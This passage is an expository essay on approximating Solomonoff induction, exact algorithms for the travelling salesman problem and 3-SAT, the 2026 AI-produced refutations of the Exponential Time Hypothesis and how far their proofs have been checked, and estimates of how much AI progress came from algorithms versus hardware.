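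Two further tests examined whether the networks had learned something general. Transformers trained only on random programs did slightly better than chance on the 15 tasks. But transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs did better. A program that generates a pattern continues to generate it after 256 symbols, so a predictor that had found the program would not have failed on the longer sequences.

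The results are consistent with Achille and Soatto's theorem that a solver learns almost nothing from data generated by the universal prior. The theorem compares the trained solver with one that already uses the universal prior, and it counts bits, not the time needed to compute them. A new network starts without the prior, and training gives it a fast way to approximate predictions that would otherwise take a huge calculation.

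The factor 2ˡ reappears in the amount of data needed. The networks saw 64 million sequences in total. If all seven instructions were equally likely, a particular program of nine instructions would have turned up once or twice, and one of twelve would almost certainly never have appeared. Grau-Moya and colleagues produced 137 times as many interesting programs by choosing likelier combinations of instructions. They prove that this preserves universality if every program keeps some chance of appearing. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a program with a tiny chance still won't appear in 64 million samples.

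### What a small average error can hide

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much damage an imperfect approximation can do. They measure the imperfection by η, the number of bits by which the predictor's average log loss over a whole sequence exceeds the ideal mixture's. They used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

In an environment whose shortest program has K bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes a total squared error of order K at most. For an imperfect predictor, the limit becomes

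order of K + η · 2ᴷ.

For example, if η is 0.001 and an environment has a weight of 2⁻³⁰ in the mixture, the ideal predictor's total error in that environment is at most about 21, while Li and Teng's bound for the imperfect predictor is about 1.2 million.

They show that the exponential term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor. It copies the ideal mixture until it sees a particular opening, which has probability 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture, and then guesses fifty-fifty for the next million symbols. Each guess adds at most one bit to the log loss, but the opening is so rare that the log loss averaged over the mixture rises by less than 0.001 bits. In an environment that always begins with this opening, the predictor makes all million guesses, and each adds ½ to its squared error. Predictors that fail this badly exist for infinitely many environments.

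When averaged over environments according to their weights in the mixture, however, the imperfect predictor's extra squared error is at most 0.69 · η, or 0.0007 in the example. A predictor could therefore get excellent results on an evaluation that samples tasks in proportion to their frequency in training, yet fail disastrously in a rare environment. The construction proves only that such predictors are possible, and gives no evidence that training tends to produce them. A network may well carry over patterns from common environments to rare ones.

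Li and Teng also show how to limit the extra error on a rare family of tasks. If the family makes up a share λ of the training mixture, its extra error is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. With η = 0.01, raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred lowers their bound from about 7,600 to about 9. This result supports adding examples of important but rare tasks, but it assumes that the network approximates the new mixture as closely as the old one.

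The choice of universal machine matters more for an imperfect predictor than for Solomonoff's. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching machines changes Solomonoff's error bounds by an amount of order c. But if an imperfect predictor is trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's, its extra error can include a term of order 4ᶜ · η. When c is 10, 4ᶜ is about a million.

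### Language models as approximations of universal induction

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could regard a language model's ability to learn new tasks from its prompt as a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". A model trained on many kinds of text has to infer which kind it has been given, and it does this best by weighing the possible sources against one another. The context-tree experiment shows that networks can learn to do this almost perfectly when the sources are simple. Human text also has an advantage over the output of random programs, because more of it involves tasks people care about.

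Achille and Soatto add that a language model can be the basis of a universal solver, one that is slower than any specialised solver by at most a constant factor. This is a weak requirement, because a system qualifies if it gives every program some positive probability, however small. A language model that gave the right program a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would still qualify, but the constant is at least one divided by that probability, so finding the program would take longer than is physically possible.

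A more literal approach is to have a language model propose hypotheses and then weight them. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, had GPT-4 propose six rules for each of a set of small grid puzzles. They weighted each rule by its accuracy on the examples multiplied by a score for brevity, then combined the rules' predictions for each square. This method spread confidence more evenly than a standard one that favours the most accurate rules.

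Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is no longer universal, because no weighting can help if GPT-4 never generates the right rule. Their formula can also exclude the right rule when GPT-4 does generate it, because the brevity score falls linearly from 1 for the shortest of the six rules to 0 for the longest. The longest rule therefore gets no weight, even if it is the only correct one. Solomonoff's prior never reduces an explanation's weight to zero for being long, which is why his predictor can recover from poor early predictions.

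Hilberg's law suggests another difference. If the information that texts share grows without limit, a model with fixed memory cannot predict human language perfectly, no matter how much data it trains on. Achille and Soatto point out that a model able to look things up in an external store avoids this problem.

The comparison with universal induction helps explain why one network can learn so many tasks just by predicting text. It gives less support to premise 1 of the 2012 argument, which needs an algorithm with general intelligence. Solomonoff's predictor has a small total error in every computable environment with a short program, including ones nobody has thought to test. For a trained network, the theory guarantees comparable accuracy only on average over the mixture it learned from, so its performance on unfamiliar problems has to be tested case by case.

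## Faster algorithms for hard search problems

A better algorithm speeds up a search for anyone who knows it, on a computer they already own, while learning from earlier solutions helps only the machine that did the learning. Premise 2 of the 2012 argument is that the computation needed for general intelligence stays fixed even if nobody improves the algorithm, but people have enormously improved the algorithms for many hard search problems. This progress is easy to misread, because an algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than its rivals' even though it is slower at every problem size anyone will ever encounter, and a program can become thousands of times faster without a better worst-case guarantee.

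### From every tour to every set of cities

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit each of n cities once and return home by the shortest route. With 25 cities, he can visit the 24 others in 24! orders. Each tour appears twice in this count, once in each direction, so there are 24!/2 different tours, or about 3 × 10²³. A computer that checks a billion tours a second would need about ten million years to check them all.

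Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method in 1962. The best way to finish a tour depends on which cities the salesman has already visited and where he is now, but not on the order in which he visited them. If he has visited ten cities and is in the tenth, there are 9! = 362,880 possible orders for the other nine, and the method keeps only the shortest. It builds up a table, starting with the smallest sets of cities:

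1. For each city, record its distance from home.
2. For each larger set S and each city j in S, find the shortest path that starts at home, visits all of S and ends in j. The path reaches j from some other city i in S, and the table already contains the shortest way to visit the rest of S and end in i. Add the distance from i to j, and keep the lowest total over all choices of i.
3. When S contains every city except home, add the distance back and take the shortest result.

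There are about 2ⁿ sets, up to n possible last cities for each, and up to n choices for the city before that, so the method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 25 cities, this is 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, or about 20 seconds at a billion steps a second.

| Cities | Different tours | Held–Karp steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 102,400 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶² | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 76 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁹ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

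The cost has changed from super-exponential to exponential. A twenty-sixth city multiplies the number of tours by 25, but it only slightly more than doubles the Held–Karp steps. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training run, enough to go through every order of 26 items, would be enough for 76 cities, and fourfold annual growth would add nearly two cities a year. (Memory would run out long before that, because the table for 76 cities has about 6 × 10²⁴ entries.)

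### How people solve problems with 85,900 cities

Specialists solve far larger problems than this table suggests. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a custom-made computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, and even the number of steps Held–Karp would need has nearly 26,000.

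Their program, Concorde, builds on a method that George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used in 1954 to solve a 49-city problem by hand. The method gives every road a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the road, and requires the numbers at each city to add up to 2. Finding the numbers that give the shortest total length, with each road's length multiplied by its number, is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The answer is usually not a tour, since it may use half of a road or consist of two separate loops. But every tour meets the same requirements, so no tour can be shorter than this total length.

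Concorde then looks for a requirement that every tour meets but the current answer doesn't. For example, a tour must use at least two roads between any group of cities and the rest, which rules out separate loops. Adding the requirement and solving again raises the lower limit. If Concorde can't find another useful requirement, it splits the problem into two cases, one in which the tour uses a particular road and one in which it doesn't. Once the lower limit reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is the shortest. For the 85,900 points, Keld Helsgaun had already found the shortest tour with a program that improves tours step by step, and the proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

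The theory doesn't guarantee any of this, because in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every arrangement of distances, including contrived ones. On an ordinary map, a good tour nearly always goes from each city to a close neighbour, so the program can ignore most roads. For cities scattered at random, the lower limit is typically within about 1% of the best tour's length even before the program adds its more elaborate requirements, so the program has few alternatives left to rule out.

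In *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2021), Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong arranged points so that the best tour becomes nearly a third longer than the basic lower limit as the number of points grows. The solver Concorde needed several days for an arrangement of 200 points, more than a million times as long as for a standard test problem of similar size.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

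Theorists who want to know whether hard problems require exponential time in the worst case usually study 3-SAT. An input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions, called clauses, on n on/off variables. Each clause rules out one setting of up to three variables, such as "A on, B off, C on". The task is to find out whether some setting of all n variables satisfies every clause.

Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ trials. A clause with three variables rules out one of the eight settings of those variables, so a search needs only seven branches to fix all three. Repeating this gives at most 7^(n/3) branches, or about 1.91ⁿ. Better methods have reduced the base to about 1.31. For 100 variables, that means roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

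Progress on such problems usually means reducing the base. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) reduces it from 1.8619 to 1.6991, among methods that use little memory, for the problem of connecting all the points of a network by a tree with as many end points as possible. For a network of 100 points, this cuts the running time by a factor of about 9,400, equivalent to about 13 doublings of computer power.

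Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such progress has a limit for 3-SAT. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some constant c above 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms cannot bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps.

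Researchers used ETH to show that other problems are hard too. If a fast method for some scheduling problem would also give a subexponential method for 3-SAT, ETH implies that the scheduling problem has no fast method. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

### Two refutations by AI models

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI models had disproved ETH. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both models found their algorithms on 16 October. Anthropic says its model wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input. Each algorithm counts the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which also settles whether there are any, in a claimed

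2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent is n divided by √(log n)/log log n, up to a constant. This divisor eventually exceeds any number, so the cost falls below 2^(cn) for every c above 0, as a refutation requires.

But the divisor grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1 for a million variables and 2 for 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. The best older methods already divide the exponent by about 2.6. Even if the constant in the new bound were 1, the new algorithms would overtake them only at about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables.

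*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the method behind the bound. Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting problem into a network of K nodes, where each pair shares a string of bits. Each node has a table with a number for every setting of its strings. To get the answer, one multiplies the nodes' numbers for each setting of all the strings, then adds the products. With S shared bits in total, doing this directly takes 2^S steps.

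The algorithm rewrites the conditions that make nodes agree on their shared strings as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. Each term is easy to evaluate if the nodes are merged in the right order, and the merged groups form a new network to which the algorithm applies the same method. Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Starting from two nodes, t levels give K = 2^(2ᵗ) nodes and an exponent of S/√(2ᵗ). Since 2ᵗ is log₂ K, the exponent is S/√(log₂ K).

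### How far people have checked the proofs

Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check guarantees that the proof establishes the theorem as stated in the file, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the paper.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but this bound would still refute ETH. Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, but AI models wrote the proof, and other copies of the same models compared it with the paper. Novaknown reports that one volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

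The Lean proofs also measure time on an idealised machine, whereas the papers state their bounds for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who independently replicates such proofs, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcement, and on 6 November he reported checks that close it for both companies. In his records, he lists two points as still open: Claude agents wrote the connecting proof, and some of its steps are still in prose.

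OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to organise an outside review, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. They are unpaid and have warned that their involvement does not certify the claim. By 28 November 2026, they had published no verdict and set no date for one, although they had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year. Anthropic has appointed no outside reviewers.

Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated, as he told AFP in an interview that The Standard published. Lance Fortnow, who writes a well-known blog on computational complexity, considers the hypothesis dead, though he has not verified the proof himself. Impagliazzo is not yet completely certain. He has reason to be careful, because László Babai's celebrated algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error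 in it. (Babai then repaired it.)

A shorter proof may settle the question sooner. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted a self-contained 18-page refutation. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas are their own. If their argument holds, ETH is false even if both companies' papers contain errors.

### Crossover sizes too large for the universe

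The crossover size is the problem size at which an asymptotically faster algorithm starts to beat the best one in use. Majdoddin calculated it for the published bounds and then improved Anthropic's algorithm to lower it. Some estimates are for formulas with as many clauses as variables, which are easier to solve than 3-SAT formulas in general.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Estimated crossover size |
|---|---|---|
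| Anthropic's, as published | One clause per variable | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | One clause per variable | 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | All 3-SAT | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | All 3-SAT | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |
| OpenAI's, by the route in its appendix | One clause per variable | 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |

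Even the smallest of these formulas could not exist, because it would have 2⁴²⁰ clauses and the visible universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. These figures use only the main term of each bound, so the true crossover sizes are, if anything, larger.

Tuning the constants would not fix this. To beat the older methods on general 3-SAT, the exponent per shared bit has to fall to the order of 1/10,000. If it falls as 1/√(log₂ K), where K is the number of nodes, reaching exactly 1/10,000 takes 2^(100,000,000) nodes. It would take 2^(10,000) nodes if the exponent fell as 1/log₂ K, and 100 million if it fell as 1/√K.

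Majdoddin proves that no "grid algorithm" can do better than 1/log₂ K. A grid algorithm arranges the nodes in a rectangle at each level and merges them by rows and columns, whatever pieces it uses within the rectangle. Anthropic's algorithm and all of Majdoddin's improved versions are grid algorithms. No grid algorithm can therefore beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

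The theorem does not rule out other designs. OpenAI's method is outside the family the theorem covers, but its constants are 100 to 10,000 times too large. Even with improvements that Majdoddin could justify but not prove, its crossover size stays near 2^(370,000). A usable algorithm in the style of Anthropic's would need a kind of rewriting that no known construction provides, and Majdoddin argues that even this would not be enough.

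Majdoddin wrote the paper with Claude models within days of the announcement. Another researcher, Tulsyan, independently arrived at the same 2³³⁸⁵⁸ for Anthropic's published algorithm, but Tulsyan's note does not cover the theorem behind the 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ figure. Impagliazzo told AFP that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough, so better methods of another kind may well appear.

The refutation has already led to new algorithms with the same limitation. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) gives an algorithm for deciding whether k additions and deletions of links can split a network into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. The best older method took about 1.62ᵏ steps. The new algorithm's running time is subexponential in k, but one of its constants is above 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, and Firbas and Sorge say it is not competitive at practical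 sizes.

Levin's 1973 universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any other method of finding solutions. If ETH is false, it has therefore always solved satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in subexponential time. Nobody could prove this until 2026, and the proof does not make the search any faster.

The blind search for a program doesn't benefit either. Expressing "some 1,000-bit program passes this test within a million steps" as a 3-SAT formula in the usual way requires variables for every step of the run as well as for the program's bits, so n is at least a million. With a constant of 1, the new bound for a million variables is about 2⁹⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs takes about 2¹⁰²⁰.

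### Conjectures that could replace ETH

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis because the divisor in their exponent grows more slowly than any power of n. Brunner and colleagues prove that this statement about 3-SAT, which several researchers had recently named "Weak ETH", is equivalent to the hypothesis.

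Most results that relied on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, the standard way of turning a 3-SAT formula into a problem about a planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) squares its size, so under ETH the exponent for the planar problem had to grow at least as fast as √n. The older hypothesis only requires it to grow faster than n^(0.5−ε) for every ε > 0. For a problem where the lower bound on the exponent used to be n, choosing ε = 0.01 reduces that bound from 1,000 to 933 when n = 1,000.

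Results that depend on a logarithm in the exponent are lost with this change. To preserve some of them, Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate conjecture about choosing one point from each row of a k × k grid so that all the chosen points are linked. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers many others from a standard assumption about finding k mutually linked points in a large network.

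| Conjecture | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, for some c above 0 | False if any of the proofs holds |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis, or Weak ETH | 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above 0 | Still plausible |
| The same kind of limit for clauses of any length | A base below 2 for formulas with unlimited clauses | Open |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | An exponent that grows more slowly than k log k | Open |
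| FPT ≠ W[1] | Finding k linked points among n in F(k) · nᶜ steps, with c fixed | Open |
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT in polynomial time | Open |

Daniel Lokshtanov estimates that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's summary of a WIRED report. The proofs in such papers still show what would follow if ETH were true. For results without the delicate logarithms, the same argument can often give a new conclusion under Brunner and colleagues' framework.

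### Faster programs with the same guarantee

SAT solvers used to check chip designs and software had improved hugely long before 2026, but not because of better worst-case bounds. Modern solvers set one variable after another, work out what follows, and use contradictions to rule out other assignments. Suppose switching A on leaves no possible value for B, and the solver sets forty unrelated variables after A and before B. Simple backtracking can run into the same contradiction 2⁴⁰ times, once for each setting of the forty. A modern solver traces the contradiction back to A, adds a clause that A must be off, and returns straight to the decision about A.

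This kind of learning works well on formulas from engineering, where most contradictions involve only a few variables, but the worst case is still exponential. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes.

Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared progress in solvers with progress in hardware in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They ran modern solvers on a twenty-year-old computer and twenty-year-old solvers on a modern computer, using the same 200 formulas. The better algorithms mattered at least as much as the better hardware. The comparison is not entirely even, because the modern solvers benefited from years of tuning on formulas like these but had to run on a computer with far less memory than they were written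 for.

Integer programming has an even longer record. The task is to choose whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send on each route, that minimise a cost within given limits. Like Concorde, solvers combine linear programs, extra requirements and splitting into cases. Bixby, who founded the company behind the CPLEX solver, compared its releases from 1991 to 2007 on the same computer and found a speed-up of more than 29,000 times, or about 15 doublings in 16 years. The largest jump, about tenfold, came in the late 1990s, when the developers added many ideas that theorists had published years or decades earlier.

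Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold and colleagues covered a later period in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022):

| Type of problem | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 20 | about 9 | about 180 |
| Integer programs | about 20 | about 50 | about 1,000 |

The speedups behind these averages vary greatly between problems. Koch and colleagues think the averages understate the algorithms' contribution, because modern solvers take only seconds on many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. The factor of 50 is much smaller than Bixby's 29,000 partly because it covers a period that starts after the jump of the late 1990s.

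SAT and integer programming attract a lot of commercial effort, so they may not be typical. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied a much wider range of problems in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, with each family solving one problem. For each family, they used the big-O formulas to calculate the number of steps at several problem sizes, then compared the yearly improvement with that of hardware.

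About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For moderately large problems, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware. The share rises with problem size because an algorithm whose step count grows more slowly saves more steps on larger inputs. Replacing n² steps with n log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand, and about 33 million when n is a billion.

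Comparing formulas this way mostly ignores constants, so algorithms that nobody would run can count as progress. It also misses progress like that in SAT solving and integer programming, where programs have become thousands of times faster although the formula is still exponential. Even with constants ignored, the ETH refutations would not count as progress at these sizes, because at a billion variables the new exponent is about 0.9n, higher than the 0.39n of older methods.

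## How much of AI's progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware

No formula gives the number of steps it takes to train a language model to a given level of skill, so researchers have to measure how fast AI algorithms improve. They choose a score on some test and compare how much computation developers needed to reach it in different years. They call the fall in that amount algorithmic progress. If a score takes 10²⁴ operations one year and 10²³ the next, the algorithms have become ten times as efficient. "Algorithm" here means everything except the quantity of computation, including the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of data.

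Effective compute expresses better methods in units of hardware. It is the computation a developer performs multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so a run of 10²⁵ operations with methods three times as efficient as last year's counts as 3 × 10²⁵. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. The factor of 3 doesn't apply to a blind search through programs, because a better way to train a neural network doesn't help a computer try every program.

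### Estimates from 1.7 to 60 times a year

The first estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which found that better image-recognition algorithms were worth a doubling of computation every nine months.

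*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a nearly threefold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Growth in computation still contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

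Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects them and adds a guess by its author, Anson Ho, who led some of the studies. The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
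|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, recalculated with newer data | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Parker Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median over levels of capability | 16 | – |
| MIRI, weighted average over levels | 60 | – |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20 | 2 to 200 |

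(The ranges are not all of one kind. Ho's best guess and MIRI's expectation come with 80% intervals, and the range for December 2025 spans several families of models.)

The higher figures partly measure something different from the lower ones. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It also measured catch-up progress, meaning how little computation later developers need to match a level already reached. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. No such shortcut exists for building a model better than every existing one, so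 a 60-fold yearly rate of catch-up progress doesn't imply that the best models improve as if their computation grew that fast.

MIRI's method is also sensitive to a few data points. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and the line's slope gives the rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that pace continued for a year, the rate would be 5¹², or about 244 million times a year. Published estimates of the computation used to train company models are also often guesses. A reply in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites three levels of capability that don't depend on the most doubtful models and still give rates of 16 to 26 times a year.

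The statistical studies have a different weakness, which is that they assume all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the companies with the best methods also build the largest models, the studies can attribute the effect of better methods to model size, or the reverse. Whitfill has argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, and Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

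*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is for the computation used in training and another is for the cost of running a finished model.

### Taking the improvements apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by experiment which inventions produced this factor of 22,000. They trained a small modern Transformer and then replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. For each version, they measured how much computation it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error.

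| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| An optimiser that adapts the step size for each adjustable number (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

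The estimated gains didn't multiply. Their product, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with the Transformer, was 21.7, but the complete modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare the tests behind these estimates to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

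Some changes are hard to test in a small network, so Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies. These gave a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them raises the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

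### A gain that grows with the size of the run

The missing factor could come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and plotted loss against computation. In both cases, the results closely followed

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α,

where C is the computation and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM's computation has to grow as the Transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. So when a developer gives a Transformer ten times as much computation, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much to keep up, and the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times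 as much to reach 4.4.

Most other changes showed no such effect. A Transformer without its post-2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer, so its disadvantage hardly grew with scale.

The other improvement that depended on scale was a change in how developers divided computation between a larger network and more data. Advice from OpenAI researchers in 2020 implied that a developer with 100 times the computation should make the network about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each. The old advice wastes little computation in small training runs, but more and more as runs get larger.

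Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else they counted for 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute algorithmic progress largely to many small improvements.

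The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues, and it depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curve extends five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the total throughout that range. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. With equal attention, the LSTM might do better than the extrapolated curve.

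However, there is also evidence of large algorithmic gains on a fixed, modest target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a network to the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target stayed the same, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growing budgets can explain the fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that modernising four Transformer components together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. The two results may be partly compatible, because code that makes fuller use of a chip shortens training without reducing the number of operations, which is what Gundlach and colleagues count. Their study also stops at 2023.

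Better data could explain much of what remains. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and often artificial text aimed at the skills they wanted. He notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Ho finds this persuasive but not sufficient, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data and still found very fast progress. He does note that models improved during the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

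### Why the credit has no clean division

If the factors in effective compute were independent, dividing the credit would be simple. With yearly factors of 3 for algorithms, 2.5 for investment and 1.5 for better chips, algorithms account for 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, investment for 38% and better chips for 17%. The share for algorithms rises to 58% if their factor is 6, and falls to 36% if it is 2.1, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' total. Better chips contribute the least in all three cases, and most of what people loosely call hardware progress came from higher spending.

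But this division assumes that an algorithm gives the same gain in a small run as in a large one. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gained a factor of about 8 at 10¹⁵ operations, while the same switch together with the Chinchilla correction gained about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10²² operations. Counting the switch before the growth in computation therefore credits algorithms with a factor of 8, and counting it afterwards credits them with 1,300. The difference, a factor of more than 100, requires both the better algorithms and the added computation, and the data give no basis for assigning it to either.

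The same effect can make a single invention look like a steady stream of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how researchers make this mistake. They compare a new method with the older one it replaced, and when its lead grows with larger training runs, they take the growth as a sign of further discoveries. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with increasing amounts of computation. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

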